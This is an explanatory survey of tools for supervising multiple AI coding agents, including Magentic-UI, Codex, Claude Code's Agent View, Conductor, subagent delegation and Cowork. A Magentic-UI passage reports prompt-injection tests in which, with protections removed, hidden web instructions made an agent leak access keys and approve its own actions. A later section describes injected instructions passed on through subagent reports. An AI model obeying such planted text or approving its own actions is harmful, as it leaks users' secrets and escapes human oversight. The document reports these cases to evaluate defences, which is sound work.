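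Cursor also isolated agents, but did so to let several attempt the same task. Its *New Coding Model and Agent Interface* describes running up to eight agents on a single prompt, each with its own copy of the code. One of these attempts may be better than what a single agent would produce, but someone has to find it. In the forum thread *Cursor 2.0.x*, one user complained that there was no way to compare the results or choose between them.

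### Magentic-UI

The coding products let people run more agents before there were good ways to work with them. In July 2025, *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presented a Microsoft research system meant to improve how people work with agents. The system could browse the web, write code and handle files, and its lead agent could assign steps to the user as well as to subagents.

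In the main example, an employee asks the system to book a seat on the next day's shuttle to work. It proposes a plan in plain sentences, and she corrects the booking link and the pick-up point before accepting it. While the agent works, she can take over its browser to choose another seat, then hand control back. She enters her payment details and approves the booking herself. Meanwhile, a second session summarises new research papers for her. Afterwards, she can check the booking by reviewing the agent's steps and screenshots or asking questions about them. She can also save the plan for next time.

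The designers decided which actions needed approval by whether the user could undo them. The system always requested approval before actions like uploading a file and never before actions like scrolling. Clicking a button could be harmless or could buy something, so a separate model judged those cases. Otherwise, the lead agent was supposed to consult the user only for clarification or when the other agents had failed. The team chose this rule through informal testing because it lacked the kind of data on when to interrupt that Horvitz's calculation requires.

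The researchers then evaluated the system in four ways. Working alone, with models from early 2025, it correctly answered 42.5% of the questions in GAIA, a set of research and reasoning tasks on which people score 92%. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, its browsing agent succeeded 82.2% of the time. The median successful run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237, so a session that runs unusually long may be worth checking.

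Next they tested whether help improved the results, using a language model in place of the user on 162 GAIA tasks:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a simulated user running a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a simulated user who had extra information | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues regard these gains as a lower bound, since a real person could step in at any time. However, the simulated user's extra information was a human-written plan for each task, which often contained the answer. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal it, but when the agent gave no final answer, the simulated user supplied one. This happened in 18% of tasks, so it could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. The smaller improvement with the stronger model is better evidence that occasional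 help is useful, although a simulated user that replies at once is more attentive than most real users.

Twelve people, all with some experience of agents, then used the system for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They rated the system 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, where the average is about 68, but only five agreed they would like to use it frequently. Eight complained about delays, and several wanted to leave the agents running in the background for that reason.

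Their comments also suggest that the number of interruptions matters less than what they are about. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague. Participants varied in how closely they checked the agent's work. One read the code and every screenshot, while another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and decided to trust it anyway. The study had no comparison group and did not measure productivity, so it cannot show that people worked better with these features than without them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues later used the system to study how well people find an agent's errors (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026).

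The last evaluation consisted of 24 attempted attacks, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None succeeded with the normal protections on. When the researchers removed the protections, hidden instructions led the agent to send out private access keys and, in another case, to log in to its own control interface and approve its own actions. The second case shows that an approval button is a safeguard only if the agent cannot reach it. The researchers wrote the 24 scenarios themselves, so the test provides little evidence about attacks they had not thought of.

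## Screens for watching and steering many agents (2026)

In early 2026, the companies behind coding agents began to build screens that showed many agents at once, which programmers had been following in separate terminal tabs. OpenAI released the Codex app for Mac in February and for Windows in March, describing it as a command centre for agents. OpenAI said the main difficulty had shifted from what agents can do to how people direct and supervise them, and that code editors and terminals did not suit this work.

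OpenAI made the claim while introducing a product, and its figures do little to support it. More than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month, which shows demand for coding agents but not what held their users back. The developers' accounts in the ParallelPilot interviews are better evidence. The announcement's main demonstration, however, involved almost no direction. Codex built a racing game from one opening prompt and follow-ups picked at random from ten generic ones, such as an instruction to play the game, find missing features and add a few. Such prompts can improve a game, but they would not have helped the shop owner's website agent, which needed one particular correction.

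### Inside the Codex app

The app sorts threads into projects, which are usually folders of code. OpenAI's *Codex app features* advises programmers who keep two programs in one repository to make a separate project for each, so that the sandbox includes only that project's files. How a user divides her work into projects therefore affects which files each agent can access. For each new thread, she chooses whether the agent works directly in the project folder, in a worktree or in the cloud.

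After an agent changes code, the app shows a diff, which marks the lines added and removed. The user can attach a comment to a line for the agent to address, undo part of the change, or open the file and fix it herself. In the basket.js example, she could comment "once per order, not once per product" on the line that adds $5 for delivery, which saves her the time of explaining which line she means. She can also comment on parts of a web page in the app's built-in browser. This helps if she can see that a button is in the wrong place but doesn't know which code puts it there.

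The Codex app was a separate program for only five months. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced the app's merger into the ChatGPT desktop app, which also includes ordinary chat and an office agent called ChatGPT Work. Programmers can still set Codex as the view that opens first.

### Scheduled runs and the queue where results wait

The app can also start agents by itself. The user writes an instruction and sets a schedule, and the results of each run go to a review queue. OpenAI's staff used these automations for tasks such as sorting new bug reports and summarising failed tests. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, runs with something to report appear in a section named Triage, which works like an email inbox, and the app archives the rest.

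This keeps the inbox short, but it leaves the agent to decide what is worth reading. If a nightly run checks the forms on the shop's website, an empty inbox could mean that every form works or that the agent has been testing an old copy of the site. The user can change a filter to see all the runs, but she would need a reason to. OpenAI recommends trying the instruction by hand first and reviewing the first few results. That should catch a task that is wrong from the start, but not problems that develop months later.

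Some automations start afresh each time, while others return to an existing thread and keep its earlier conversation. OpenAI calls the second kind "Heartbeat Automations", according to VentureBeat. They suit jobs such as watching a long process until it finishes. OpenAI advises users to write down what the agent should do each time it runs, how to decide whether anything is important, and when to stop or ask for help.

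Automations can run when nobody is there to answer a permission prompt. Where the user's organisation allows it, they therefore run without asking for approval and rely on the sandbox for protection. If the sandbox is read-only, any step that needs to change a file fails. If the user has granted full access, the agent can change files, run commands and use the network without asking, which OpenAI describes as an elevated risk.

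Scheduled runs also remove a limit on the amount of work. A programmer who starts every session herself will usually stop when she has too much to review, but scheduled runs continue. Suppose her automations produce eight findings a day, each takes six minutes to check, and she has half an hour a day to check them. She checks five and leaves three, so fifteen are unchecked by the end of a working week. She can then run the automations less often, set a stricter threshold for what they report, or check each finding less carefully.

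OpenAI has since extended scheduling beyond code. By July, a scheduled task in ChatGPT could also start in response to an event, such as an email with feedback on a presentation. The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* describes a page that lists all of a user's scheduled tasks and lets her pause, edit or delete them. Research tasks send an alert only when something has changed.

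### Later screens from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic redesigned its desktop app for programmers in April, with a sidebar that lists all active and recent sessions. *Redesigning Claude Code on desktop for parallel agents* describes a programmer who has agents reorganise old code in one repository, fix a bug in another and write tests in a third, and who checks on each as results come in. The app automatically archives a session when its pull request merges or closes.

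In May, Anthropic added Agent View, the terminal control screen with the six status labels, to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* gives much the same reason for it that Suraj gave for building Agent Navigator, which is that users otherwise have to keep track of tabs and a mental list of what to deal with next. Anthropic still labels Agent View a research preview.

OpenAI released a terminal dashboard on 20 August that shows whether each session is working, needs input or has a result ready (Vaughan, 2026, *The codex agents Dashboard*). By November, the dashboard was named the agent command center, and OpenAI had updated it that month to mark unread results and let users search older tasks by name, opening words or folder, according to Releasebot's collection of the company's release notes, *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

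| Screen | Released in 2026 | Where it runs | How it arranges sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex app | February | Desktop | By project |
| Claude Code desktop redesign | April | Desktop | In one sidebar, with filters and optional grouping by project |
| Agent View | May | Terminal | By state, or by folder if the user prefers |
| Codex dashboard | August | Terminal | By project |

In 2025, GitHub already had a page for following several Copilot tasks, and Cursor had an editor for several agents. The newer screens let users do more of the checking and answering in one place.

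### Grouping by state or by project

Grouping sessions by state puts those that need the user at the top. Anthropic places sessions with an open pull request and sessions that need input above those still working, whichever project they belong to. But the user may have to answer a question about a shop's website, then one about a client's booking system, then another about the website, and recall the details each time.

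Grouping by project puts related sessions side by side, so the user is more likely to notice a clash between two agents, like the one over dollars and cents, before the merge. However, a blocked session can sit halfway down the list. When the user groups by folder, Agent View reduces this problem by starting each row with its state as a coloured word.

Neither arrangement shows everything at a glance. In Agent View, the "Completed" group includes sessions that failed or that the user stopped, so she has to check the colour of the icon to tell them apart. When the list outgrows the screen, Agent View folds away older successes but keeps failures visible.

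### One blocked session, from alert to answer

Suppose the programmer gives the merge conflict in basket.js to a new session in Agent View and goes back to other work. By Anthropic's account of the screen, what follows looks something like this:

1. The agent cannot tell whether the discount should cover delivery, so it asks. Its row moves to the "Needs input" group, the icon turns yellow, and the question appears on the row.
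2. If Agent View is open in another window, Claude Code sends a notification through the terminal, and the title of the tab changes to show that one session is awaiting input. If she is working in a different Claude Code session, a count of waiting agents at the bottom of her screen goes up within about ten seconds.
3. She selects the row and presses the space bar. A panel shows the full question and how long the agent has been waiting, say three minutes.
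4. If the agent has offered choices, such as "goods only" and "goods and delivery", she presses a number key. Otherwise she types an answer. For some questions, she can press Tab to get a suggested reply and edit it before sending.
5. If she wants to see the code first, she opens the full session, where Claude Code adds a short recap of what happened while she was away.
6. She sends her answer and the agent continues. If the message cannot get through, Claude Code saves it and delivers it when the session's process next starts.

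Answering in the panel takes a few seconds, so most of the delay here is the three minutes before she looked. In the fan-out formula, the alert reduces waiting time and the panel reduces interaction time. The second saving is riskier because she is answering from a sentence or two, which leave out anything the agent did not report, such as also applying the discount to gift vouchers. A ready-made reply makes it even easier to agree without checking the work.

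Permission requests come without numbered choices, so the programmer has to type a reply or open the session.

### When to interrupt

Agent View sends an alert when a session needs input, finishes or fails, but for scheduled sessions it does so only when they need input. By default, the Codex app notifies users when a task finishes or needs approval while they are in another program. Users can change the setting so that the app always or never notifies them.

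These rules depend on the type of event, while Horvitz's calculation would also include how much the answer matters and how busy the user is. The difference grows with the number of agents. If six agents each ask one question and finish one task in an hour, the user gets an alert every five minutes on average, and a question about the wording of a button interrupts her as much as one about deleting customer records. She can avoid the interruptions by turning alerts off and checking the list between tasks, but blocked agents then wait longer.

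A company can also remove a question by choosing one answer for all users. From 31 October, the Codex app asked users who reopened it after a quit or crash whether to resume their interrupted sessions or keep them paused. By 10 November, according to Releasebot, it was resuming sessions automatically if they had been active in the past 24 hours and belonged to the same account. This is convenient after a crash, but a user who quit the app because an agent was doing something wrong might not want that agent to resume.

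### Summaries and full traces

The redesigned Claude Code app has three views of a session, Verbose, Normal and Summary, which range from showing every tool call to showing only the results. Agent View has room for one line per session. A small, cheap model writes that line at the end of each turn (the agent's work from the user's message to its final reply) and rewrites it every few minutes during long turns. Between these updates, the line repeats text from the session's own output and changes at most once every 15 seconds.

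The user therefore often reads one model's summary of another model's account of its work. If the agent wrongly reports that the contact form works, the summary will probably repeat the mistake. The summary can also omit a warning that the agent gave.

The coloured number beside a session's pull request gives her some evidence independent of the agent's description. It turns green when the automatic checks have passed and no reviewer is blocking the change. Anthropic tells users to review the change at that point, since the number can turn green before anyone has read the code. Yellow can mean either that the checks are still running or that they have failed.

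The Claude Code app offers side chats, which can draw on the main conversation but add nothing to it. The programmer can use one to ask why the agent changed the price field without disturbing its work. If she spots a mistake during the side chat, she still has to send the correction to the main session. Codex has added a similar feature to its terminal version. Some experiments have now tested whether richer displays of an agent's work help people catch errors.

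### Queuing, steering and stopping

Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes two ways to send a correction while the agent is working. The user can steer, which adds the message to the current turn, or queue the message for the next turn. The user can also stop the agent.

| Choice | When it takes effect | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | After the current turn | Adding another task |
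| Steer | During the current turn | Correcting the present task |
| Stop | The agent breaks off the turn | Preventing further damage |

Even steering takes effect with a delay. According to GitHub, tools built on Copilot hold a steered message and insert it just before the next request to the model. Suppose the owner writes "leave the layout alone" after the website agent has started a command that publishes its new layout. The model will receive her message only after the command has finished, when the new layout may already be live.

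The same word can also mean different things in practice. In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user expected the Steer button to insert an instruction into the work in progress, but Codex finished its turn first. He found this useful for lining up several steps. Bugs may explain part of the confusion, since a Codex update in November fixed some cases where steered messages failed to reach a running turn. According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*, Cursor holds ordinary follow-ups until the turn ends and has a separate key combination for sending one immediately.

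Mistaking a queued message for an immediate one matters most when something is going wrong. Vaughan describes a Codex command that sends a message to a background session without opening it. One of his sample messages is an instruction to stop and summarise the work so far. But he says the command queues messages until the current turn ends, so an agent that was damaging files would receive the instruction only after finishing that turn.

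Agent View has a keyboard shortcut for stopping a session, but pressing it again within two seconds deletes the session from the list and sometimes deletes its worktree too. The record of the conversation stays on the user's computer.

### Control from a phone

An agent can stop for an answer at any moment, including when its user is away from a desk. On 14 May, OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) announced that users could control Codex through the ChatGPT phone app. The agent keeps running on the user's computer or a remote machine, and files and passwords stay there. The phone receives screenshots, test results, diffs and requests for approval.

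One of OpenAI's examples is a programmer who sets an agent to reorganise some code before leaving for work. During her commute, the agent finds two possible approaches and needs her to choose. She compares them on her phone and picks one, so the agent makes progress during the rest of the journey instead of waiting for her to arrive.

Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026) cautioned that people who approve an agent's actions on a small screen while doing something else may make more mistakes. The risk probably depends on the decision. Choosing between two approaches is manageable on a phone if the agent has described them fairly, but reading a change of several hundred lines is not. The app allows both, so users have to recognise which decisions should wait until they are at their desks.

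In July, OpenAI also added voice control to Codex on the desktop, with a link to iPhones. According to OpenAI (2026), users can start tasks, ask about progress and coordinate several agents in one spoken conversation. Speech seems well suited to asking which agents are waiting, but much less suited to checking what they have written.

### Conductor and the independent screens

Agent View lists Claude Code sessions, and the Codex dashboard lists Codex sessions. A programmer who uses both needs two screens, unless she uses a screen from an independent company that lists both kinds of session.

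Conductor was among the best known of these. Charlie Holtz and Jackson de Campos founded the company in 2024 and launched the app in July 2025. Conductor later recalled that writing most of one's code with agents still "felt crazy" at the time. The app ran agents from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI side by side, each in its own copy of a project. On 4 November 2026, news broke that Meta had bought the company for an undisclosed price. *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026) reported that the team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta had launched its own coding agent, Muse Code, in August.

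It is easy to get the closing dates wrong, because the hosted service and the desktop app have different ones. Conductor set out this timetable:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2026 | No new users; existing paying users keep the paid features for free |
| 13 November 2026 | The hosted service, Conductor Cloud, becomes read-only |
| 20 November 2026 | Conductor Cloud shuts down and the company begins deleting its data |
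| Early 2027 | The desktop app starts to wind down |

The desktop app is to receive new models and critical bug fixes until early 2027. The company hopes to have a replacement by then, but has not described it or given an exact end date for the old app. Cloud users had 16 days from the announcement to move their work.

The purchase matters partly because an independent screen makes it easy to change agents. A programmer can give the same task to Claude Code and Codex, compare the results and use the better one next time. A company that sells its own agent has a reason to make that agent the default, or to support rivals' new models late or not at all. Meta has shown no sign yet that it intends to do this, and the promise of new models for the old app suggests that it does not. But Meta now makes that decision, and it competes with the companies whose agents Conductor runs. Those companies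 may also be less willing to help a rival's product work well with their agents.

Such a screen can also handle a lot of private information, including code, instructions and traces from several companies' agents. Records of where each agent succeeds and fails would be valuable to a model developer. Conductor says it has never sold its users' data or trained models on it and never will, and that it will delete the data when the app closes.

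Users can still leave Conductor fairly easily, because their code is in git and Claude Code and Codex run without it. But they lose a single place to supervise both agents. They have to learn two sets of labels and controls on the companies' own screens, and each company decides how to summarise its own agent's work.

Other independent screens remain. Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into T3 Code*, describes T3 Code, which works with several companies' agents and lets users approve actions from any device. Synara supports Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Google's Antigravity, among others. Three weeks after the Conductor news, the designer Matt Birchler published the code of his app, Workbench, for anyone to copy and change. A buyer could not take that code away from people who already had it, but somebody would have to keep it working as the agents change. In *Workbench is now open source (and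 supports Codex)*, Birchler (2026) writes that he has just added support for Codex and has very likely missed something, because he mostly uses other tools.

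## Agents that direct other agents for the user

With control screens such as Agent View, the user decides which agents to start and what to tell each one. A lead agent makes these decisions for her and combines the subagents' results. She then follows one conversation instead of several, but she no longer writes the instructions for most of the agents.

### One request, from the owner to the subagents and back

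Suppose the shop owner asks a lead agent which of her three suppliers she should keep next year. Earlier in the conversation, she mentioned that one of them, Harlow, replaced its price list in September. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that handles questions like this, and Anthropic documents how subagents start and report in Claude Code. Combining the two, her request might go like this:

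1. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it separately, in case the conversation grows too long and the software cuts part of it. The owner cares most about late deliveries before Christmas but didn't say so, and the plan is all about price.
2. The lead agent starts one subagent per supplier and writes each a task description. A new subagent normally sees neither the owner's conversation nor the files the lead agent has read. The description for the Harlow subagent leaves out her remark about the new price list.
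3. The subagents work at the same time. The Harlow subagent finds two price lists. The report agent that the owner started herself stopped and asked her which list was current, but Claude Code's subagents do not have the tool for asking the user questions. This one picks the older list.
4. Each subagent returns a summary, and the rest of what it read stays in its own context. The Harlow summary gives the prices but not the date of the list.
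5. The lead agent can start more subagents if something is missing. Nothing seems to be, so it recommends Harlow as the cheapest.

In Anthropic's research system, another agent then matches the claims to their sources. The owner could find the old price list if she opened the cited source and noticed its date, but she couldn't learn from any source that the agents had ignored late deliveries.

Anthropic had similar problems when its lead agent originally gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so the company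 added rules for how many agents to use: one for a simple fact, two to four for a direct comparison, and perhaps more than ten for complex research.

The lead agent in that 2025 system could not correct its subagents once they had started, but a lead agent in Claude Code now can. Claude Code also offers forks, which are subagents that inherit the whole conversation. A fork would have seen the remark about Harlow's new prices, but it would also have inherited the lead agent's assumption that only price mattered.

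A subagent's report can also pass on a prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction on a supplier's web page to recommend that supplier. Claude Code labels the report as a subagent's words, which do not have the user's authority, and flags text that imitates system messages or mentions certain permission settings. It does not check whether the content is malicious.

### How much of the subagents' work the user can see

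Agent View does not list subagents, but a Claude Code session shows them in a panel below the input box. The user can open a running subagent, read its transcript and send it a message. When a subagent succeeds, its row disappears at once, and for 30 seconds a hint shows where to open the transcript. After that, the user has to find the file on their computer, where Claude Code keeps it for 30 days by default. Someone who checks the session between other tasks will probably read only the lead agent's account.

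Permission prompts from background subagents appear in the main session with the subagent's name. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, it also applies to the lead agent, even if she was thinking only of the subagent's task.

Claude Code also has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which each teammate is a full session. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, teammates can message each other and take work from a shared list, and the user can talk to any of them directly. Agent teams suit jobs such as testing rival explanations for a bug, but they cost more than subagents. A teammate can ask the lead agent to approve a plan, but Claude Code approves it as soon as the request arrives, without the lead agent reviewing it. The teammate's edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts.

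OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that Codex users can switch to a subagent's thread and inspect it. However, they cannot read the lead agent's instructions to the subagent. The Decoder reported that Codex had encrypted these instructions since early June, leaving an unreadable string in the session history. If a subagent used Harlow's old prices, the user might see the mistake but could not tell whether the lead agent had failed to mention the new list or the subagent had ignored it.

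Someone asked OpenAI in a bug report to store a readable copy on the user's computer. In *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, Vaughan (2026) found that the request was still open on 25 July. An OpenAI contributor had declined the change, saying the protocol was still under development.

Other companies can build delegation into their own products through OpenAI's programming interfaces, including the Responses API (covered in OpenAI's *Multi-agent*) and the newer Agents API. Users of those products see only what the developer chooses to show. OpenAI's sample code for the Responses API displays the lead agent's text to the user and logs the subagents' text.

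| Product | Who decides to use subagents | Default limits | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The model or the user | 20 at once, three layers deep | Each subagent's transcript |
| Codex (June 2026) | The user | 6 open threads, one layer deep | Each subagent's thread, without the lead agent's instructions |
| Responses API (July 2026) | The model, if the developer allows it | 3 at once, any depth | Which agent did what, with messages between agents encrypted |
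| Agents API (October 2026) | The model, if the developer allows it | 6 at once | Each subagent's history, sometimes without the messages between agents |

By September, OpenAI offered a setting called Ultra on some accounts and models. It lets ChatGPT start subagents without being asked. At other settings, the user still has to ask for them.

Developers can also misread the records, because a completed "create" or "wait" action in the Agents API does not mean that the subagent has finished its task. A progress bar that counted these actions could fill up while subagents were still working.

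### When dividing the work helps

A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's own set of research questions. The team of agents did especially well on questions that could be split into many separate searches. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the work and found them, while the single agent ran one search at a time and failed.

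Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a broader comparison, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six kinds of task. They gave single agents and teams the same total allowance of steps, so that a team could not win simply by doing more work. These are the average scores for single agents and for teams with a lead agent:

| Task | Single agent | Team with a lead agent | Relative change |
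|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing reported software problems | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Work in a terminal | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The software and terminal results come from only 20 tasks per set-up, so the small difference for software means little. The contrast between finance and Minecraft is much clearer. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every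 agent could already see the inventory. The team then spent much of its allowance on messages.

The owner's question about suppliers is more like the financial tasks, since agents can study each supplier separately. Each step in repairing the contact form depends on the last, so that job is more like making the wall.

Kim and colleagues also tested teams without a lead agent. Across all the kinds of team and task, the average change was −0.3%, but changes ranged from 80.8% better to 70% worse, so the average is little help in deciding about a particular job. As a rough guide, they suggest that extra agents tend to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Extra agents can also reduce performance below that threshold. On the terminal tasks, single agents succeeded only 34% of the time, and adding a lead agent still made the results worse.

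Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for teams whose separate answers are joined together without checking, and 4.4 for teams whose lead agent checks them. These numbers estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

### What division costs

The results from Anthropic and from Kim and colleagues differ partly because Anthropic did not limit its team of agents to a single agent's budget. Models process text in units called tokens, and the number of tokens largely determines the cost of a run. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team cost almost four times as much as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information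 online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

Anthropic concludes that its teams of agents work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. A single agent cannot always use as many because its context fills up. Running subagents in parallel and letting each use several tools at once also cut the time for complex research questions by up to 90%.

A newer result suggests that the 45% guide does not hold for stronger models with larger budgets. *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Ultra raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of terminal tasks from 88.8% to 91.9%. This cut failures by more than a quarter, even though the model was already far above the threshold. Ultra combines subagents with the highest level of reasoning effort, so the subagents may not account for the whole gain. Vaughan warns that on unsuitable tasks Ultra can use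 up the budget without a matching improvement and sometimes makes the output less coherent.

Programming is harder to divide than research. In 2025 Anthropic thought that most coding tasks had too few independent parts for a team of agents. OpenAI recommends using parallel agents first for jobs that mostly involve reading, such as exploring code or summarising, and being more careful when several agents make edits. In the Agents API, subagents share one set of files, so two of them could overwrite each other's changes to basket.js within a single request. Claude Code can avoid this by giving each subagent its own worktree.

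There is still little evidence on how these costs grow with team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly examined either the number of agents or how efficiently they communicate, and seldom how the two together affect software development.

An agent can also score well on tests yet have problems that a person would notice. Anthropic's human testers found that early research agents tended to choose content farms, which publish pages designed to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. The company then added guidance on source quality.

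### OrchVis

Before work begins, OrchVis, the system Zhou proposed in 2025, shows the user how the lead agent has understood her request. It separates goals from tasks. A goal is a result the user wants, such as a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400. A task is a way of achieving it, such as searching for flights or applying a coupon.

Zhou uses a trip to San Francisco as an example. The system divides the request into goals the user can edit, covering the flight, hotel and itinerary. It then turns the goals into conditions that software can check and assigns the work to subagents. The user sees each goal's progress, but task details stay hidden unless she opens them.

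In the example, the outbound flight clashes with an evening show. The software highlights both goals and opens a panel that shows how the goals depend on each other, which subagents' work conflicts, and possible repairs. The user can compare the predicted effects of each repair on progress, risk and cost. Only the affected work pauses while she decides.

For each goal, the software reports whether the agents have achieved it, and also gives a score:

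score = share of hard constraints met + λ × share of soft constraints met

Hard constraints are requirements, soft constraints are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a trip has four requirements and two preferences. A plan that meets every requirement but neither preference scores 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. A plan that breaks one requirement but meets one preference also scores 1, because 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The user therefore needs to see whether a plan meets every requirement, as well as its score.

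OrchVis can only check goals that someone has stated. If the shop owner never mentions late deliveries, no condition covers them. Seeing "lowest price" listed as the goal might remind her, but this is untested because Zhou left both benchmark tests and user studies for future work. The paper cites earlier research in which people preferred working through one coordinating agent to managing several themselves, but they could prefer this and still miss more mistakes than they would managing the agents directly.

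### AgentGUI's automated manager

AgentGUI can use another language model, called a manager, to check an agent's work. The manager breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the trace and the files, and writes a report. It then either marks the session as solved or sends the report to the agent, which resumes work.

Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on an invented patient's medical chart of 98 files. An agent had to produce 15 files from it, each bringing together different information. If the agent did not finish, the manager audited its work once and the agent tried to correct the problems. There were 50 runs for each of four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model:

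| Size of the agent's model (billions of parameters) | Completion before the audit | Completion after one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 26% |
| 2 | 54% | 70% |
| 4 | 44% | 78% |
| 9 | 92% | 98% |

The manager accounted for at most 1% of the tokens used. The model with 4 billion parameters gained the most, probably because the manager pointed out when its files were missing. That model tended to write file paths in a form that the sandbox rejected, so some of its files were not saved at first.

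The scorer checked only whether the 15 files were present, so an agent could have filled them with wrong diagnoses and still counted as successful. The experiment therefore shows that an audit can get an agent to deliver missing files, but not that it makes their contents more accurate. A short program could have listed the missing files, and some of the agents might have done better on a second attempt without any advice.

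The manager's model had 27 billion parameters, three times as many as the largest agent's. In OpenAI's Responses API, the lead agent and its subagents all use the same model. Judging the quality of an equally capable agent's work is probably harder than noticing a weaker agent's missing files. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading models found only a small fraction of the errors in raw traces.

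## Coding agents rebuilt for people who do not program (2026)

Most of the people who first ran several agents, or let one agent direct others, could read the code the agents wrote. In January 2026, Anthropic began offering much the same agent to people who cannot read code.

### Why a coding agent can do office work

A coding agent can run commands on a computer, and those commands are useful for much more than programming. The tool that runs a test can also rename 300 photographs or extract the text from a contract. If no existing program does the job, the agent can write a short one, run it once and discard it. To sort a folder of downloads by month, it might use a few lines of code, which the user never sees, to list the files with their dates, make a folder for each month and move the files. Willison had been calling Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He thought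 it mainly needed an interface outside the terminal and a name that would not scare away people who don't program.

Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, said people were already using Claude Code for holiday research and slide decks, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic reports that its marketing and data staff had begun using Claude Code instead of the chat program for jobs with many steps. But staff at an AI company have plenty of colleagues to ask for help, so their success is weak evidence of how an ordinary office worker would manage in a terminal.

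### What Cowork changed

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January as a research preview for Mac users who paid $100 or $200 a month. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, described it as a general-purpose agent. Willison thought it was ordinary Claude Code in a less intimidating interface, with a sandbox already set up.

Cowork users chose a folder rather than opening a code repository, and they worked in a tab of Claude's desktop app, beside the chat and code tabs, rather than in a terminal. A side panel ticked off the steps of the task and listed the files and services in use. Users could still see the commands by expanding part of the conversation. Willison had Claude Code examine the app, and it found that Cowork ran a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. A programmer might have set up something similar by hand, but Cowork's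 users got it without needing to know it existed.

Anthropic's *Release notes* and launch announcement record how the product grew:

| Date in 2026 | Change to Cowork |
|---|---|
| 16 January | Available on the $20 Pro plan |
| 10 February | Available on Windows |
| 24 February | Plugin marketplace and controls for organisations |
| 25 February | Scheduled tasks |
| 17 March | Control from a phone (preview) |
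| 23 March | Computer use, in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen (preview) |
| 9 April | General release on Mac and Windows |
| 7 July | Web and phone versions, with sessions on Anthropic's servers |
| 16 September | Cowork's abilities begin to appear in every Claude conversation |

Anthropic also changed where the work happens. Its *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes a design in which commands and code run in the virtual machine, while Claude reads and edits files directly on the user's computer. The app's permission rules, not the virtual machine, limit those edits to folders the user has connected.

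Since 6 October, new Cowork tasks on individual plans run on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* states that users cannot switch back. A task now continues when the user closes their laptop, but Anthropic's servers process any local file it opens. Anthropic directs people who want new tasks to stay on their own computers to Claude Code, the programmers' tool that Cowork was meant to replace for people who do not program.

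### From receipts to an expense report

Suppose the shop owner wants an expense report for March. By Anthropic's account of the current version, the job goes roughly like this:

1. She copies 60 photographed receipts into a new folder and connects it through Claude's desktop app. She asks for a spreadsheet with one row per receipt and a total for each category.
2. Claude makes a plan, which she can review before it starts. This is a good moment to mention that her accountant counts parking as travel.
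3. Claude works in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers and fetches copies of the photographs through the desktop app. If she closes the app, the session continues but cannot reach the remaining receipts.
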